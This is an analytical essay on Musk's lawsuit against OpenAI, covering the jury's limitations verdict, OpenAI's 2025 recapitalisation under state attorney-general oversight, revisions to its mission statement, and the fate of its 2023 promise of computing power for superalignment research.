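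OpenAI treated that email as decisive. It argued that Musk knew the for-profit company existed and had acted to protect his own name, yet alleged no fraud for years. Musk answered that OpenAI had told him too little to judge what the company was. Altman's email had assured him that investors understood they "should never expect a profit". But according to the January ruling, the cap was "north of $250 billion", and the nonprofit would share in the residual returns only after investors had reached it. OpenAI also moved all its employees and "substantially all" of the nonprofit's intellectual property into the new company. The judge found no evidence that Altman had told Musk about this transfer or the specifics of the cap, although the 100-fold limit was in the public announcement.

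These omissions are the best evidence for Musk's side. A donor who hears that a charity has opened a subsidiary to raise money for its mission would not know that the charity has handed over nearly everything it owns. But under *Fox*, what a reasonable investigation would have found also matters. Musk had the draft terms in his inbox, people close to him were receiving information about OpenAI's plans, and Altman was writing to him directly. A few questions in 2019 would probably have uncovered the transfer, since every employee had just moved to a new employer. They might not have uncovered the cap's dollar amount, and because Musk did not ask, nobody knows what Altman would have told him.

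OpenAI also changed a public document relevant to Musk's other condition, open source. In its founding certificate, filed with Delaware in December 2015, OpenAI said it would "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable". In April 2020 it amended this to say that it would seek to "distribute" the technology for the public benefit. Any donor who compared the two versions would have seen that the words "open source" were gone, though few donors read corporate filings. The original wording, with "seek to" and "when applicable", was also loose enough that OpenAI could have kept most of its technology closed without plainly breaking the commitment.

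### Microsoft's investments and the 2020 tweet

In July 2019 Microsoft announced that it would invest $1 billion in OpenAI LP. Under the agreements Microsoft became OpenAI's exclusive supplier of cloud computing. It also gained the exclusive right to sell one of OpenAI's models for a year, during which OpenAI could not make that model open source.

In September 2020, when the press reported that Microsoft had exclusively licensed OpenAI's language model GPT-3, Musk tweeted that the deal looked like "the opposite of open" and that Microsoft had in effect "captured" OpenAI, according to the January ruling. He had made his last payment to OpenAI on September 14. Microsoft's lawyer, Russell Cohen, brought up the tweet repeatedly during the trial, according to Piedmont Exedra.

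The tweet is stronger evidence than anything Altman sent because it shows what Musk thought, whereas an unanswered email shows only what he could have read. It also describes something close to the wrong he later sued over. Musk cannot use the argument that helped Paula Nelson, who said she had never seen the news coverage of her diet drug, because he was publicly replying to the coverage. In his favour, people exaggerate on social media, and someone can complain that a charity has fallen under a company's influence without suspecting that it has misused their money. But a major donor who believes that Microsoft has captured his charity seems to have enough reason to investigate. If the limitation period began with the tweet, Musk had until September 2023 to bring the charitable trust claim, eight months after the deal that he says finally alerted him to the problem.

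Notes of an October 2020 Microsoft meeting record someone saying "we are effectively owning", apparently about OpenAI, and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, speaking of the need to think through Musk's view of a "closed openai". In February 2022 Altman told Microsoft about plans to restructure OpenAI, and one stated aim was to remove the nonprofit "from formal control". Gonzalez Rogers relied on documents like these when she refused to dismiss the claim that Microsoft had knowingly helped in a breach.

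Microsoft invested another $2 billion in March 2021. In January 2023, two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Microsoft agreed to invest $10 billion more. Musk told the jury that the 2019 and 2021 deals had not troubled him, but that the defendants "stole the charity" with the 2023 deal. Molo called that deal a "horse of a different color". He could point to its size, the wider rights it gave Microsoft over OpenAI's technology, and the large equity stakes OpenAI granted its leaders, including one for Brockman worth about $30 billion at the time of the trial. Musk's side also said that the deal removed the caps on investors' profits, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026).

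The terms set out in the January ruling make the difference look smaller. Microsoft could take out up to $20 billion on its first $1 billion, or 20 times its investment. The limit was six times the investment in both later deals, at $12 billion for 2021 and $60 billion for 2023. The 2023 deal added a 20% annual increase in the limit from January 2025. The limit would double by the fourth increase, so it might never restrict Microsoft's returns, which is presumably what Musk's side meant by removing the caps. But the exclusive computing contract and the rights to sell OpenAI's models date from 2019. A donor who had accepted both earlier deals would have trouble arguing that the third was an entirely different kind of act, although it was five times as large as the second.

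### An awkward case for both sides

OpenAI and Microsoft told the jury that Musk should have suspected a wrong years earlier, and also that they had done nothing wrong. These positions are compatible, because a reasonable person can suspect a wrong that turns out not to exist. But a lawyer who makes the early warnings sound too alarming risks persuading the jury that something bad had happened.

Musk's position was harder because any proof that his co-founders had betrayed him in 2017 or emptied the nonprofit in 2019 was also evidence that he should have noticed earlier. His account worked best if OpenAI had behaved tolerably until 2023, but much of his most vivid evidence, including Brockman's notes, came from the early years. Dropping the fraud claims, which required him to prove deception in 2017 and 2018, reduced this difficulty, and he could still argue that the breach of trust came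 with the 2023 deal.

He also argued that OpenAI had changed so gradually that he neither saw nor could have seen the full extent of the change until 2023. The judge took this argument seriously enough to refuse OpenAI's two requests to throw out the case as late, holding each time that the date was a question of fact for the jury.

### The verdict

More than 20 witnesses testified over 11 days. The nine jurors began deliberating on Monday 18 May 2026, and Gonzalez Rogers meanwhile started hearing evidence on what Musk might recover. Musk's expert, C. Paul Wazzan, had traced $134 billion of OpenAI's value to the donations. The jury finished in less than two hours, and the clerk interrupted Wazzan about an hour into his testimony to say so.

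The verdict form had eight questions, beginning with timing, according to MLex's *Jury will face eight questions to reach verdict in Musk v OpenAI* (2026). Chakraborty's *Jury Rejects Tech Trust Lawsuit Over Time Limits* reports that the jurors unanimously found the charitable trust and unjust enrichment claims barred by the limitations period. Following the form's instructions, they skipped the remaining questions, so they did not consider OpenAI's arguments that Musk's delay had been unfair to others (laches) or that his own misconduct should defeat his claims (unclean hands). Daily Journal reported that the jury also found the claim against Microsoft late, but on Chakraborty's account the jurors never answered that question. That claim failed because it depended on the claim against OpenAI, as Local News Matters explains.

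The jury's role was advisory, so the judge could have disagreed with its verdict, but she accepted it immediately. She said there was "a substantial amount of evidence to support the jury's finding" and that she had been ready to dismiss the case "on the spot" (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*).

The jurors gave no reasons and did not choose a date. In their first answer, they found that Musk knew or should have known of his charitable trust claim before 5 August 2021. They may have been thinking of the 2017 emails, the capped-profit company or the tweet, and they did not have to agree on which. They did not decide whether Musk had created a charitable trust, whether anyone had breached it, or when.

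The answer does, however, suggest that jurors saw the 2023 deal as a further step in a change that Musk already had reason to question. If they had thought it was a separate wrong with its own deadline, they should have found a claim over it to be in time, because nobody could have known in August 2021 about an investment that Microsoft agreed to in January 2023. They may also have had little choice, because they had to decide whether each claim as a whole was late, and the form gave them no obvious way to allow only the newest part. Musk might have used the argument that succeeded in *Aryeh*, the photocopier case, by claiming a continuing duty to use his gifts properly, though a single investment deal is not much like a monthly bill.

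### After the verdict

The Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI* reported that Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. His chances look poor if he challenges the jury's finding, since appeals courts rarely overturn a jury's view of the facts, and the judge made much the same point. He would have a better chance arguing an error of law, for instance in her instructions to the jurors on when a claim begins.

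The appeal may have to wait, because a party in federal court can normally appeal only after a final judgment on the whole case, unless the judge enters a separate judgment on part of it. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reported that the judge would still rule in writing. As of early December 2026, there seem to be no public reports that she has issued that ruling or that Musk has filed a post-trial motion or an appeal.

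The rest of the lawsuit is still pending. On 1 July the judge appointed R. David Proctor, a senior federal judge from Alabama, to mediate the antitrust claims and all others without a final judgment, according to MLex (2026). Later that month Swift and Wilts (2026), in *Musk turns to antitrust claims over OpenAI-Microsoft alliance after charity loss*, reported that Musk had won an order that could lead the court to consider those claims. OpenAI has counterclaims for unfair competition and for interfering with its business.

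### Whether the result rewards gradual change

Musk's main complaint was that the verdict sets a precedent for looting charities. He argued that the law protects managers who take a charity's assets and then keep quiet until the deadline for suing passes. The University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* offers a milder criticism. It points out that a verdict about timing does not establish whether the complaint was right, and that the case shows how hard it is to rely on private individuals to hold nonprofits to their purposes.

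The objection about secrecy does not fit the case very well. OpenAI kept some important facts from Musk, but it announced the for-profit company and the first Microsoft investment, and Altman sent him the company's draft terms six months before the company was announced. The objection about gradual change is much stronger. Had Musk sued in March 2019, OpenAI would have replied that a capped subsidiary under a nonprofit's control was a sensible way to pay for computers, and he would probably have lost. The jury thought he should have sued before the change was plain enough to convince a sceptical judge.

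The argument against letting Musk sue so late is that other people had relied on the new arrangements. By the time of the trial, Microsoft had put more than $100 billion into OpenAI, according to Piedmont Exedra, and OpenAI's nonprofit held a stake worth about $200 billion. Musk wanted the court to remove Altman from the board and undo the for-profit structure. Undoing it in 2019 would have affected a few investors and a research staff, but by 2026 it would have affected a company that had recapitalised in October 2025 and was preparing to sell shares to the public.

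The jury did not find that Musk had held back his claims to use them as a weapon against a competitor, though William Savitt, who led OpenAI's defence, said it had. The timing does invite that suspicion, since Musk founded xAI in 2023, the year before he sued. But the limitations question did not depend on his motives, and the jurors never reached the unclean hands defence, in which OpenAI accused him of hiring away its staff to build a rival. The verdict would have been the same for a donor with no company of his own who had received the same emails and written the same tweet.

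### The four dates

The commitment in dispute was that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit working openly for the public. The date it decided to create a for-profit subsidiary is uncertain. Brockman's notes show that he, Altman and Sutskever were leaning towards a for-profit company in November 2017, but OpenAI says it decided to create the subsidiary in 2018. They had probably decided by 31 August 2018, when Altman sent out the draft terms. Only the founders had the evidence about 2017 until the lawsuit made it public.

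No court has found a breach date, and OpenAI denies that there was a breach. If the promise ruled out any for-profit company, OpenAI broke it when it launched one in March 2019. If it required only that the nonprofit's mission come before investors' returns, the more plausible breaches are the later transfer of staff and intellectual property and the January 2023 Microsoft deal. The launch was public. Employees knew about their own transfer, but Musk says he didn't know about it. The companies that signed the Microsoft deals knew the full terms.

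The disclosure date also depends on which departure from OpenAI's commitments counts. Microsoft heard of a commercial plan in March 2018, Musk saw draft terms for the for-profit company that August, and OpenAI announced the company publicly on 11 March 2019. The announcement also gave the cap on the first investors' returns as a multiple of their investment. The total in dollars and the extent of the intellectual property transfer emerged much later, in testimony for the lawsuit.

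The jury found that Musk's notice date for the charitable trust claim fell before 5 August 2021, and the evidence best fits September 2020. Microsoft had reason to wonder in March 2018, when Scott asked whether the donors knew. A donor who only read the newspapers could reasonably have accepted the 2019 announcement, which presented the company as a way to fund the mission. The exclusive licence for GPT-3 in September 2020 was a clearer warning to anyone who had given money for open research, so that donor's notice date is probably the same as Musk's.

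## OpenAI's restructuring and the attorneys general

Musk's defeat did not bind the attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters. Both are responsible for enforcing OpenAI's charitable purpose. State attorneys general have this role because a charity has no owners to object when its managers depart from its purpose, and the public it serves is too large and scattered to sue. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), Attorney General Kathy Jennings represents the charity's beneficiaries, who in this case are "all of humanity".

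### Who can enforce a charity's purpose

California's *Government Code section 12598* gives the attorney general primary responsibility for supervising charitable trusts. The office can recover the costs of a case, including experts, from the defendants, and can suspend or revoke a charity's registration. Section 12588 lets the office order people to testify under oath and produce a charity's books and papers. The attorney general can therefore investigate a suspicion before suing, which Reyes, the invented donor to Coldbrook, could not do.

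California's *Corporations Code section 5142* lists who besides the attorney general may sue over a breach of charitable trust: the charity itself, its officers and directors, anyone with a reversionary, contractual or property interest in the assets, and anyone to whom the attorney general grants "relator" status, meaning permission to sue on the state's behalf. Donors are not listed as such, which helps to explain why OpenAI disputed Musk's right to sue. Ordinary employees are not listed either, although they may be the first to see that something has changed. The section is part of a law written for California charities, so whether it applies to a Delaware charity is open to argument.

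Directors can see the evidence and have a right to act on it. In a 1964 case about a college of osteopathy that wanted to teach conventional medicine, the California Supreme Court let dissenting trustees sue, partly because an attorney general may never learn of a wrong that trustees can see. In *Turner v. Victoria* (2023), the same court held that a director who sues while in office can continue the suit after losing the seat, which protects a dissenter whom the rest of the board votes out. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, and he returned within five days. The rule would not have helped the directors who then left the board, because they had not sued.

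### Ten years instead of three

California Government Code section 12596 gives the attorney general ten years from accrual to enforce a charitable trust or sue anyone who aided a violation. The extra seven years matter a great deal for the events in Musk's case.

| Possible breach | Three-year period ends | Ten-year period ends |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI launches its capped-profit company, March 2019 | March 2022 | March 2029 |
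| Microsoft agrees to invest $10 billion, January 2023 | January 2026 | January 2033 |
| OpenAI recapitalises, October 2025 | October 2028 | October 2035 |

These dates assume that the claim accrued on the day of the event. The section does not define accrual, so OpenAI and the state could still argue over which act was the breach. The choice between the first two rows moves the deadline by almost four years. If a court applied the discovery rule, hidden facts such as the full terms of the 2019 transfer of intellectual property could push the deadline later. The rule would do little to extend the deadline for a claim about the launch, because OpenAI announced it. It is therefore safest to treat March 2029 as the deadline for any claim about the capped-profit company.

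Winning a late case might not undo much, because under section 5142 a court cannot cancel a contract if one of the parties paid in good faith without actual notice of the trust restriction. Investors who bought in after 2019 would rely on that protection. Microsoft would find it harder to do so, because its chief technology officer asked in 2018 whether OpenAI's donors knew of the company's commercial plans.

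### From the December 2024 plan to the recapitalisation

In late 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion, which would become debt unless the company adopted a more conventional structure and removed the caps on investors' profits. Jennings opened her review on 9 October, after press reports of a conversion. On 27 December OpenAI published its plan to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a public purpose named in its charter against shareholders' interests. The corporation would "run and control" the operations, and the nonprofit would pursue charitable projects in fields such as health care and education.

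Much of the early argument was about price. The Markup (2025) reported that Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen estimated a for-profit OpenAI would owe a premium of at least $30 billion. The precedent was Blue Cross of California, which gave two foundations more than $3 billion in stock after moving assets to a for-profit subsidiary in the 1990s. By April 2025 critics were more concerned with control. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, from a coalition that includes former OpenAI employees, warned the attorneys general that the plan would also end their power to protect the public, because they supervise charities and not ordinary companies.

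On 5 May OpenAI reversed course and said the nonprofit would stay in control. Fortune (2025) reported that Altman told employees the decision followed discussions with civic leaders and the offices of both attorneys general. In a follow-up letter, the Not For Private Gain coalition objected that directors of the new company would no longer have to put the mission above everything else. OpenAI was meanwhile defending itself against a separate petition from nonprofits and labour leaders, which it said contained "serious misconceptions" about its charitable focus (*Response to Petition for Attorney General Action*, 2025).

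California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, signed off on the recapitalisation on 27 October. Jennings did the same the next day, when OpenAI completed it. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the new company, a stake worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%.

It is hard to say whether the charity gained or lost financially. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) puts the charity's earlier stake at a reported 2%, but the charity also had a right to all profits above the caps. It exchanged that right for the larger stake and a warrant for an undisclosed number of additional shares if the company's value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. The coalition also points out that Altman told the US Senate in 2023 that artificial general intelligence was reserved for the nonprofit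 to govern, and that the nonprofit no longer has this right.

### What OpenAI agreed to

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) contains most of the terms, and Delaware's statement largely matches it.

The company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when deciding safety and security issues. The nonprofit board's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards or halt a release, even if the model falls below OpenAI's risk thresholds. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, may attend the company's board meetings but may not sit on that board.

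The Foundation controls the company through special shares called Class N stock. While it holds these shares, it alone appoints the company's directors, it can remove them, and the company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its stated mission or sell material assets. The Foundation's board may give up the shares.

OpenAI must give Bonta at least 21 days' written notice before the Foundation consents to a change of control, a change to the company's mission, a material cut in the Class N rights, or a move of either headquarters out of California. He may hire experts at OpenAI's expense to review the proposal. He cannot veto these changes, so if he objected and OpenAI persisted, he would have to ask a court to intervene. Members of a committee of the nonprofit's board must be available to his office twice a year, and senior company staff every quarter. The company must report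 publicly on its mission at least once a year.

The agreement seems to preserve older claims. Bonta promised only not to object to the recapitalisation, on condition that OpenAI had withheld no material facts, and he "expressly reserves all rights and waives none". The text does not release OpenAI from claims over events in 2019 or 2023. In practice, his decision not to object would still count against him, because OpenAI would ask why, after examining the whole structure, he let investors rely on it and then challenged its basis. A claim against the recapitalisation itself would probably fail unless he could show that the information he received was incomplete.

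### Compliance and the planned listing

Little of the oversight since then has been visible. WIRED's *OpenAI Confidentially Files for IPO on the Heels of SpaceX and Anthropic* reports that in June 2026 Bonta's office refused the magazine's request for records. Outsiders cannot tell whether the quarterly meetings take place or what OpenAI discloses at them.

Two terms are easier to check. By 28 October 2026 at least one director besides Kolter had to be serving only on the nonprofit's board, and a first annual report should have appeared by about the same time. Little has been reported about either. Another term requires OpenAI to publish its Charter, a 2018 statement of principles that includes a promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. In 2026 OpenAI issued new principles that put less emphasis on artificial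 general intelligence and, in Index.vn's reading, could let OpenAI put its own interests ahead of universal access. OpenAI has kept to the agreement's wording if the new principles supplement the Charter, but the term has lost much of its value if they replace it in practice. The 21-day notice rule does not cover such a change.

OpenAI also filed confidentially in June to sell shares to the public (Ghaffary and Lipschultz, 2026, *ChatGPT maker OpenAI confidentially files for IPO, a week after Anthropic*). Fortune (2026) gave its valuation as $852 billion and quoted the company as saying the filing "gives us the option to go public sooner". A month earlier, ten other attorneys general, led by Montana's Austin Knudsen, had asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to vet the listing closely. They were concerned about Altman's personal investments in companies that deal with OpenAI and about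 the risk to state pension funds that would have to buy the shares, according to Bloomberg Government's *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI’s Public Offering* (2026).

A stock market listing does not appear to require the 21-day notice by itself, because the Foundation could keep its Class N shares. But it would add many shareholders with no interest in the mission.

### What the public records showed

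Anyone could have read OpenAI's promises long before the agreement. California's charity registry received OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017) on 28 August 2017. The attached certificate of incorporation "irrevocably dedicated" OpenAI's property to its charitable purposes and barred any private person from benefiting from its income or assets. OpenAI had received its first assets in January 2016 and should have registered within thirty days, so it seems to have been about a year and a half late.

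These papers prompted a warning nine months before Jennings opened her review. On 9 January 2024 Public Citizen (2024) quoted the registration to Bonta and urged him to investigate whether to seek OpenAI's dissolution. The same month, according to OODA Loop's summary, WIRED reported that OpenAI had stopped letting the public see its governing documents, financial statements and conflict-of-interest rules, although its tax filings had said since its founding that anyone could. This was a better warning sign than most, because it came almost a year before the conversion plan and any outsider could have checked it by asking for the documents.

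OpenAI also files a tax return every year, Form 990, that includes a description of its mission. In February 2026, *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) compared the returns for 2016 to 2024 line by line. A charity must show its recent returns to anyone who asks, so the earliest an outsider could have read one is roughly the date it was signed. Databases can take much longer to post them. For three of the returns, the dates below are when the nonprofit database Cause IQ posted them, and other readers may have had them sooner.

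| Tax year | Mission statement | Public from about |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 and 2017 | To advance AI for the good of humanity "as a whole", without having to earn a financial return, and to share plans openly | August 2017, when similar words reached California's registry |
| 2018 and 2019 | Promise to share plans openly removed | 15 November 2019 (2018 return signed) |
| 2020 | "As a whole" removed | 1 July 2023 (posted) |
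| 2021 | OpenAI will itself build general-purpose AI, where before it would "help the world build safe AI" | 16 July 2023 (posted) |
| 2022 | "Safely" added before "benefits humanity" | 19 January 2024 (posted) |
| 2023 | No change | 13 November 2024 (signed) |
| 2024 | Cut to one sentence: to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity | 17 November 2025 (signed) |

Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, counts six changes, but there were six wordings and therefore five changes. Gioino also writes that "safely" appeared in every earlier return. All of those returns mentioned safe AI in some form, but only two used that word.

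### Whether the wording tracked the conduct

Ebrahim, a scholar of nonprofits at Tufts University, noticed the last change and argued that it shows OpenAI putting profit above safety, but the evidence for this is thin. The one-sentence mission had been in OpenAI's certificate of incorporation since April 2020, so the new return made the tax form match an older legal document. That return, OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024, still refers further down to AI "that safely benefits humanity". The word "safely" in the 2023 return was also weak evidence of OpenAI's priorities, because Altman signed that return some months after OpenAI had dissolved the team to which it had promised a fifth of its computing power.

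Ebrahim is more persuasive on accountability. On safety questions, the company's directors must consider only the mission, which does not mention safety. But the company is supposed to carry out its mission by the principles of the OpenAI Charter, which include long-term safety. Weakening the Charter would therefore matter more than the missing word in the tax return.

The phrase about financial return is a clearer test. It stayed in the tax returns for 2019 to 2023, while OpenAI was running the capped-profit company. A donor who relied on the wording would have learned of the change in November 2025, more than six years after that company launched and 20 days after the recapitalisation. The removal of the promise to share plans fits OpenAI's conduct better, because in 2019 it released its GPT-2 model only in stages. But OpenAI did not sign the return that dropped the promise until November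 2019, after the staged release had begun and eight months after the capped-profit company launched, so none of the edits gave an early warning.

The figures in the same returns were much more informative. ProPublica's *Openai Inc*, a public index of the filings, shows the nonprofit's expenses falling from $51.5 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019. Wages for staff other than executives fell from $12.2 million in 2018 to about $364,000 in 2020. Contributions fell more slowly, from $33.6 million in 2019 to $3,066 in 2021. A careful reader would have seen that the charity no longer employed the people who did its research. If OpenAI signed the 2019 return in November 2020, as its usual timetable suggests, that return's figures existed nine months before the cut-off date that led to Musk's defeat.

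### A real constraint or a nominal one

The final restructuring is arguably a real constraint on OpenAI when compared with what the company first proposed. The December 2024 plan would have left the nonprofit with no control over the company and the attorneys general with almost no say in its business. Not For Private Gain, which still considers the restructuring contrary to the mission, calls the final version "a substantial improvement". An article in Fortune (2026) argues that investors will be surprised by how much power the Class N stock carries, since the Foundation could sell its entire 26% stake and still choose the board.

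The Foundation's power to appoint directors is separate from its 26% stake, so Ebrahim is mistaken to read that figure as a loss of nearly three-quarters of the nonprofit's control. Shareholders do have one way around that power, which is to remove directors by a two-thirds vote, up to a third of the board in any twelve months. If the Foundation opposed a removal and every share carried one vote, about nine-tenths of the other shares would have to support it, and it could not pass without Microsoft. The Foundation would lose that protection if it sold its shares, as the argument in Fortune supposes it could, because the new owners could vote against its directors.

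Critics who call the control nominal have a stronger argument about who sits on the boards. When the restructuring closed, every director of the nonprofit but one also sat on the company's board. CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reported critics' complaint that the deal was "full of holes". The overlap is the largest hole, because the directors are supervising themselves. The safety committee's powers also depend partly on a September 2024 document that OpenAI has not published. Legal scholars writing for the University of Western Australia describe the Foundation as controlling the company "in form" only. They note that when the nonprofit's board used its ultimate power in November 2023 and dismissed the chief executive, pressure from staff and Microsoft reversed the decision within days.

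That episode is the best evidence that legal control can fail in practice, since the nonprofit had more formal power then than it has now. But no attorney general met regularly with OpenAI in 2023, and a director who allowed a dangerous release for commercial reasons would now be going against terms that OpenAI signed with the state. The committee has formal control, but the value of that control depends on whether the committee ever stops a release that the company badly wants.

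### The four dates

OpenAI committed to having its nonprofit control the business, receive the profits above the caps and govern artificial general intelligence. It is uncertain when OpenAI decided to abandon this commitment. In February 2022, Altman told Microsoft about a plan to remove the nonprofit from formal control, and by late 2024 OpenAI had accepted money on condition that it restructure. OpenAI's leaders knew about both the plan and the condition, Microsoft knew about the plan, and the new investors knew about the condition.

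If OpenAI breached its commitments, it did so on 28 October 2025, when its restructuring ended the profit caps and the nonprofit's special role in governing artificial general intelligence. Neither the California nor the Delaware attorney general called this a breach, and the nonprofit kept a narrower form of control. OpenAI announced the new structure that day, but only the company, its advisers and the two states had seen the full documents.

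The press had reported OpenAI's planned conversion by 9 October 2024, and OpenAI published its own account of the plan on 27 December. Because the public and the attorneys general learned of the departure about a year before it took effect, they could still change its terms.

Delaware's attorney general had notice by 9 October 2024. California's attorney general, Bonta, arguably had notice on 9 January 2024, when Public Citizen wrote to him, and a donor who followed the news had notice by the end of that year. The earlier departure was the launch of the capped-profit company, which OpenAI announced publicly in March 2019. The California attorney general's office could have compared that announcement with the founding promises, which it had held since August 2017.

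## OpenAI's promise of computing power for safety research, and what employees could see

In 2023, OpenAI promised some of its computing power to safety research. Any outsider could read the filings on the company's restructuring, but it does not publish how it divides its computing power, so only insiders could see whether the researchers got it. No insider seems to have complained publicly for ten months.

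### What OpenAI promised

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI promised to devote "20% of the compute we've secured to date", spread over four years, to research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and its head of alignment, Jan Leike, led the new Superalignment team. OpenAI described the team as its "chief basic research bet" but expected "many teams to contribute".

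The words "to date" mean that OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by that day, regardless of how much it bought afterwards. Suppose it had secured 100 units, where a unit is a fixed amount of computing work. It would then have to provide 20 units by July 2027, or 5 a year if spread evenly. The table applies this to an invented company whose total use doubles every year.

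| Year starting in July | Company's total use | Promise kept in equal instalments | Promise kept mostly in the last year | A fifth of everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 50 | 5 (10% of total) | 1 (2%) | 10 |
| 2024 | 100 | 5 (5%) | 1 (1%) | 20 |
| 2025 | 200 | 5 (2.5%) | 1 (0.5%) | 40 |
| 2026 | 400 | 5 (1.25%) | 17 (4.25%) | 80 |
| All four years | 750 | 20 (2.7%) | 20 (2.7%) | 150 |

Either schedule keeps the promise as worded, and either gives safety research less than 3% of the total. Some readers expected more. The South China Morning Post reported that OpenAI was dedicating 20 per cent of the computing power "it has secured over the next four years", leaving out the words "to date". Leike also left them out when he tweeted that "20% of compute is not a small amount" (quoted in AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating 'Superintelligent' AI*, 2023). To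 check the promise, an outsider would need to know how much computing power OpenAI had secured by 5 July 2023 and how much it then used on the problem, but OpenAI published neither figure.

OpenAI also promised the computing power for work on a problem, rather than to a particular team. It could therefore count relevant work by anyone in the company, and it could close the Superalignment team without breaking the promise. Read literally, the promise has a deadline of July 2027, which has not yet arrived.

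### From the first refusals to the end of the team

*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) is the main account of what happened inside OpenAI, based on interviews with half a dozen people familiar with the team's work. OpenAI reviewed its computing budget every quarter. Between reviews, researchers could ask for "flex" compute, meaning extra processors for new projects. Kahn's sources said that senior managers routinely rejected the team's flex requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team about the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions.

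The sources disagreed about when the team's shortage of computing power began. Five said it got worse after Altman's brief dismissal in November 2023, which Sutskever had voted for. Sutskever never came back to work, and the team lost the one person with enough influence to argue for its share. Another source said the team had been short from the beginning. In December 2023 the team still published experiments in which a weaker AI model controlled a stronger one, but the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas.

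Sutskever's departure became public in mid-May 2024. Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI* dates Leike's two-word post, "I resigned", to 15 May, although Kahn dates the announcement to Friday 17 May. Leike gave his reasons that Friday, saying he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its core priorities "for quite some time" and that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" over the past few months. Bloomberg reported the same day that OpenAI had dissolved the team, according to Goldman (2024). The company moved the team's remaining members, about 25 people, to other work. Kahn's article followed on 21 May.

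All of Kahn's sources agreed that the team never received anything close to 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured as of July 2023. But the team existed for only about ten months, and in the example above, equal instalments would have given it only about 4 of the 20 units by then. Nobody has published the amount it received. OpenAI never set a schedule, so the refusals show that managers gave the work a low priority, but not that the company had fallen behind.

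### OpenAI's account

OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. Altman and Brockman had already replied to Leike on X, but did not address the 20%. They thanked him and said that safety work had to match the stakes of each new model. They described an approach based on rigorous testing and a "very tight feedback loop", which Kahn took to mean more testing of models under development and less theory about future ones.

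OpenAI also said that it had folded the team into its wider research operation. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, took that explanation seriously but accepted that critics had good reason to be sceptical. Safety researchers who work alongside the people training a model may find problems earlier and have more say in how to fix them. But a separate team has its own budget, which its members can compare with what the company promised. Once OpenAI had spread the researchers across the company, even an insider would have struggled to add up how much computing power their work was getting.

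At the end of July 2024, Altman wrote on X that OpenAI remained committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts across the whole company. He presented this as the promise made in July 2023. It was larger in one respect, since he no longer limited the amount to what OpenAI had secured by a certain date. But it was also much easier to meet, because "safety efforts" can include testing and filtering ChatGPT. The 2023 announcement had said that Superalignment's work was "in addition to existing work" on the safety of current models. If OpenAI counts that existing work towards the 20%, it has reinterpreted the promise.

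The trial of Musk's lawsuit added little about computing power. *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster* reports Sutskever's testimony that the Superalignment team had been doing the most important work at OpenAI "for the long term". Rosie Campbell, who worked on a different safety team, AGI Readiness, testified that the company had shifted its focus from research towards products. Under cross-examination she agreed that commercial AI needed enormous computing power, but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". According to Local News Matters, OpenAI told her at the end of 2024 that it would close both her team and Superalignment. The reports from May 2024 contradict this for Superalignment, so the article or the witness probably confused two separate closures. No reported testimony gave Superalignment's budget or described a refused request for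 computing power.

Natasha McCauley, an OpenAI director until November 2023, told the jury that the directors "had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". But Sutskever sat on the board while he was leading the team, so the directors did not have to rely on Altman to learn about its computing power. If the team was short of computing power from the start, at least one director could have known it in 2023.

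### Why employees stayed quiet

Kahn's sources asked for anonymity because they feared losing their jobs, their shares in OpenAI, or both. The company required departing employees to sign a separation agreement with a clause that barred them from criticising it. If they broke the clause, or even acknowledged that it existed, OpenAI could take back shares they had already earned. It told employees that anyone who refused to sign would also lose those shares.

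These terms kept outsiders from getting the kind of evidence they would have needed. People who left over a broken commitment had to choose between saying so and keeping what was, for many, most of their savings. Because the clause was secret, a journalist who noticed that former staff rarely criticised OpenAI might reasonably have concluded that they had little to criticise.

Vox exposed the agreements in the same week that OpenAI closed the team. Altman said that he was "genuinely embarrassed", that he had not known about the provision allowing OpenAI to cancel former employees' shares, and that the company had never enforced it. Vox then reported that corporate documents with his signature gave the company similar powers. Later in May, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their shares and that it was releasing them from the non-disparagement terms, except where the promise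 was mutual.

Former employees have spoken more freely since then. In April 2025 twelve of them, including Campbell, asked to file a brief in Musk's case. One of them, Markov, told Fortune (2025) that a large part of his life's savings was in OpenAI shares and that he stood "to lose a lot of money" if Musk won. So even without the clause, people who own a company's shares stand to lose money by criticising it, and they have more to lose as the company's value rises.

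### What the law protects now

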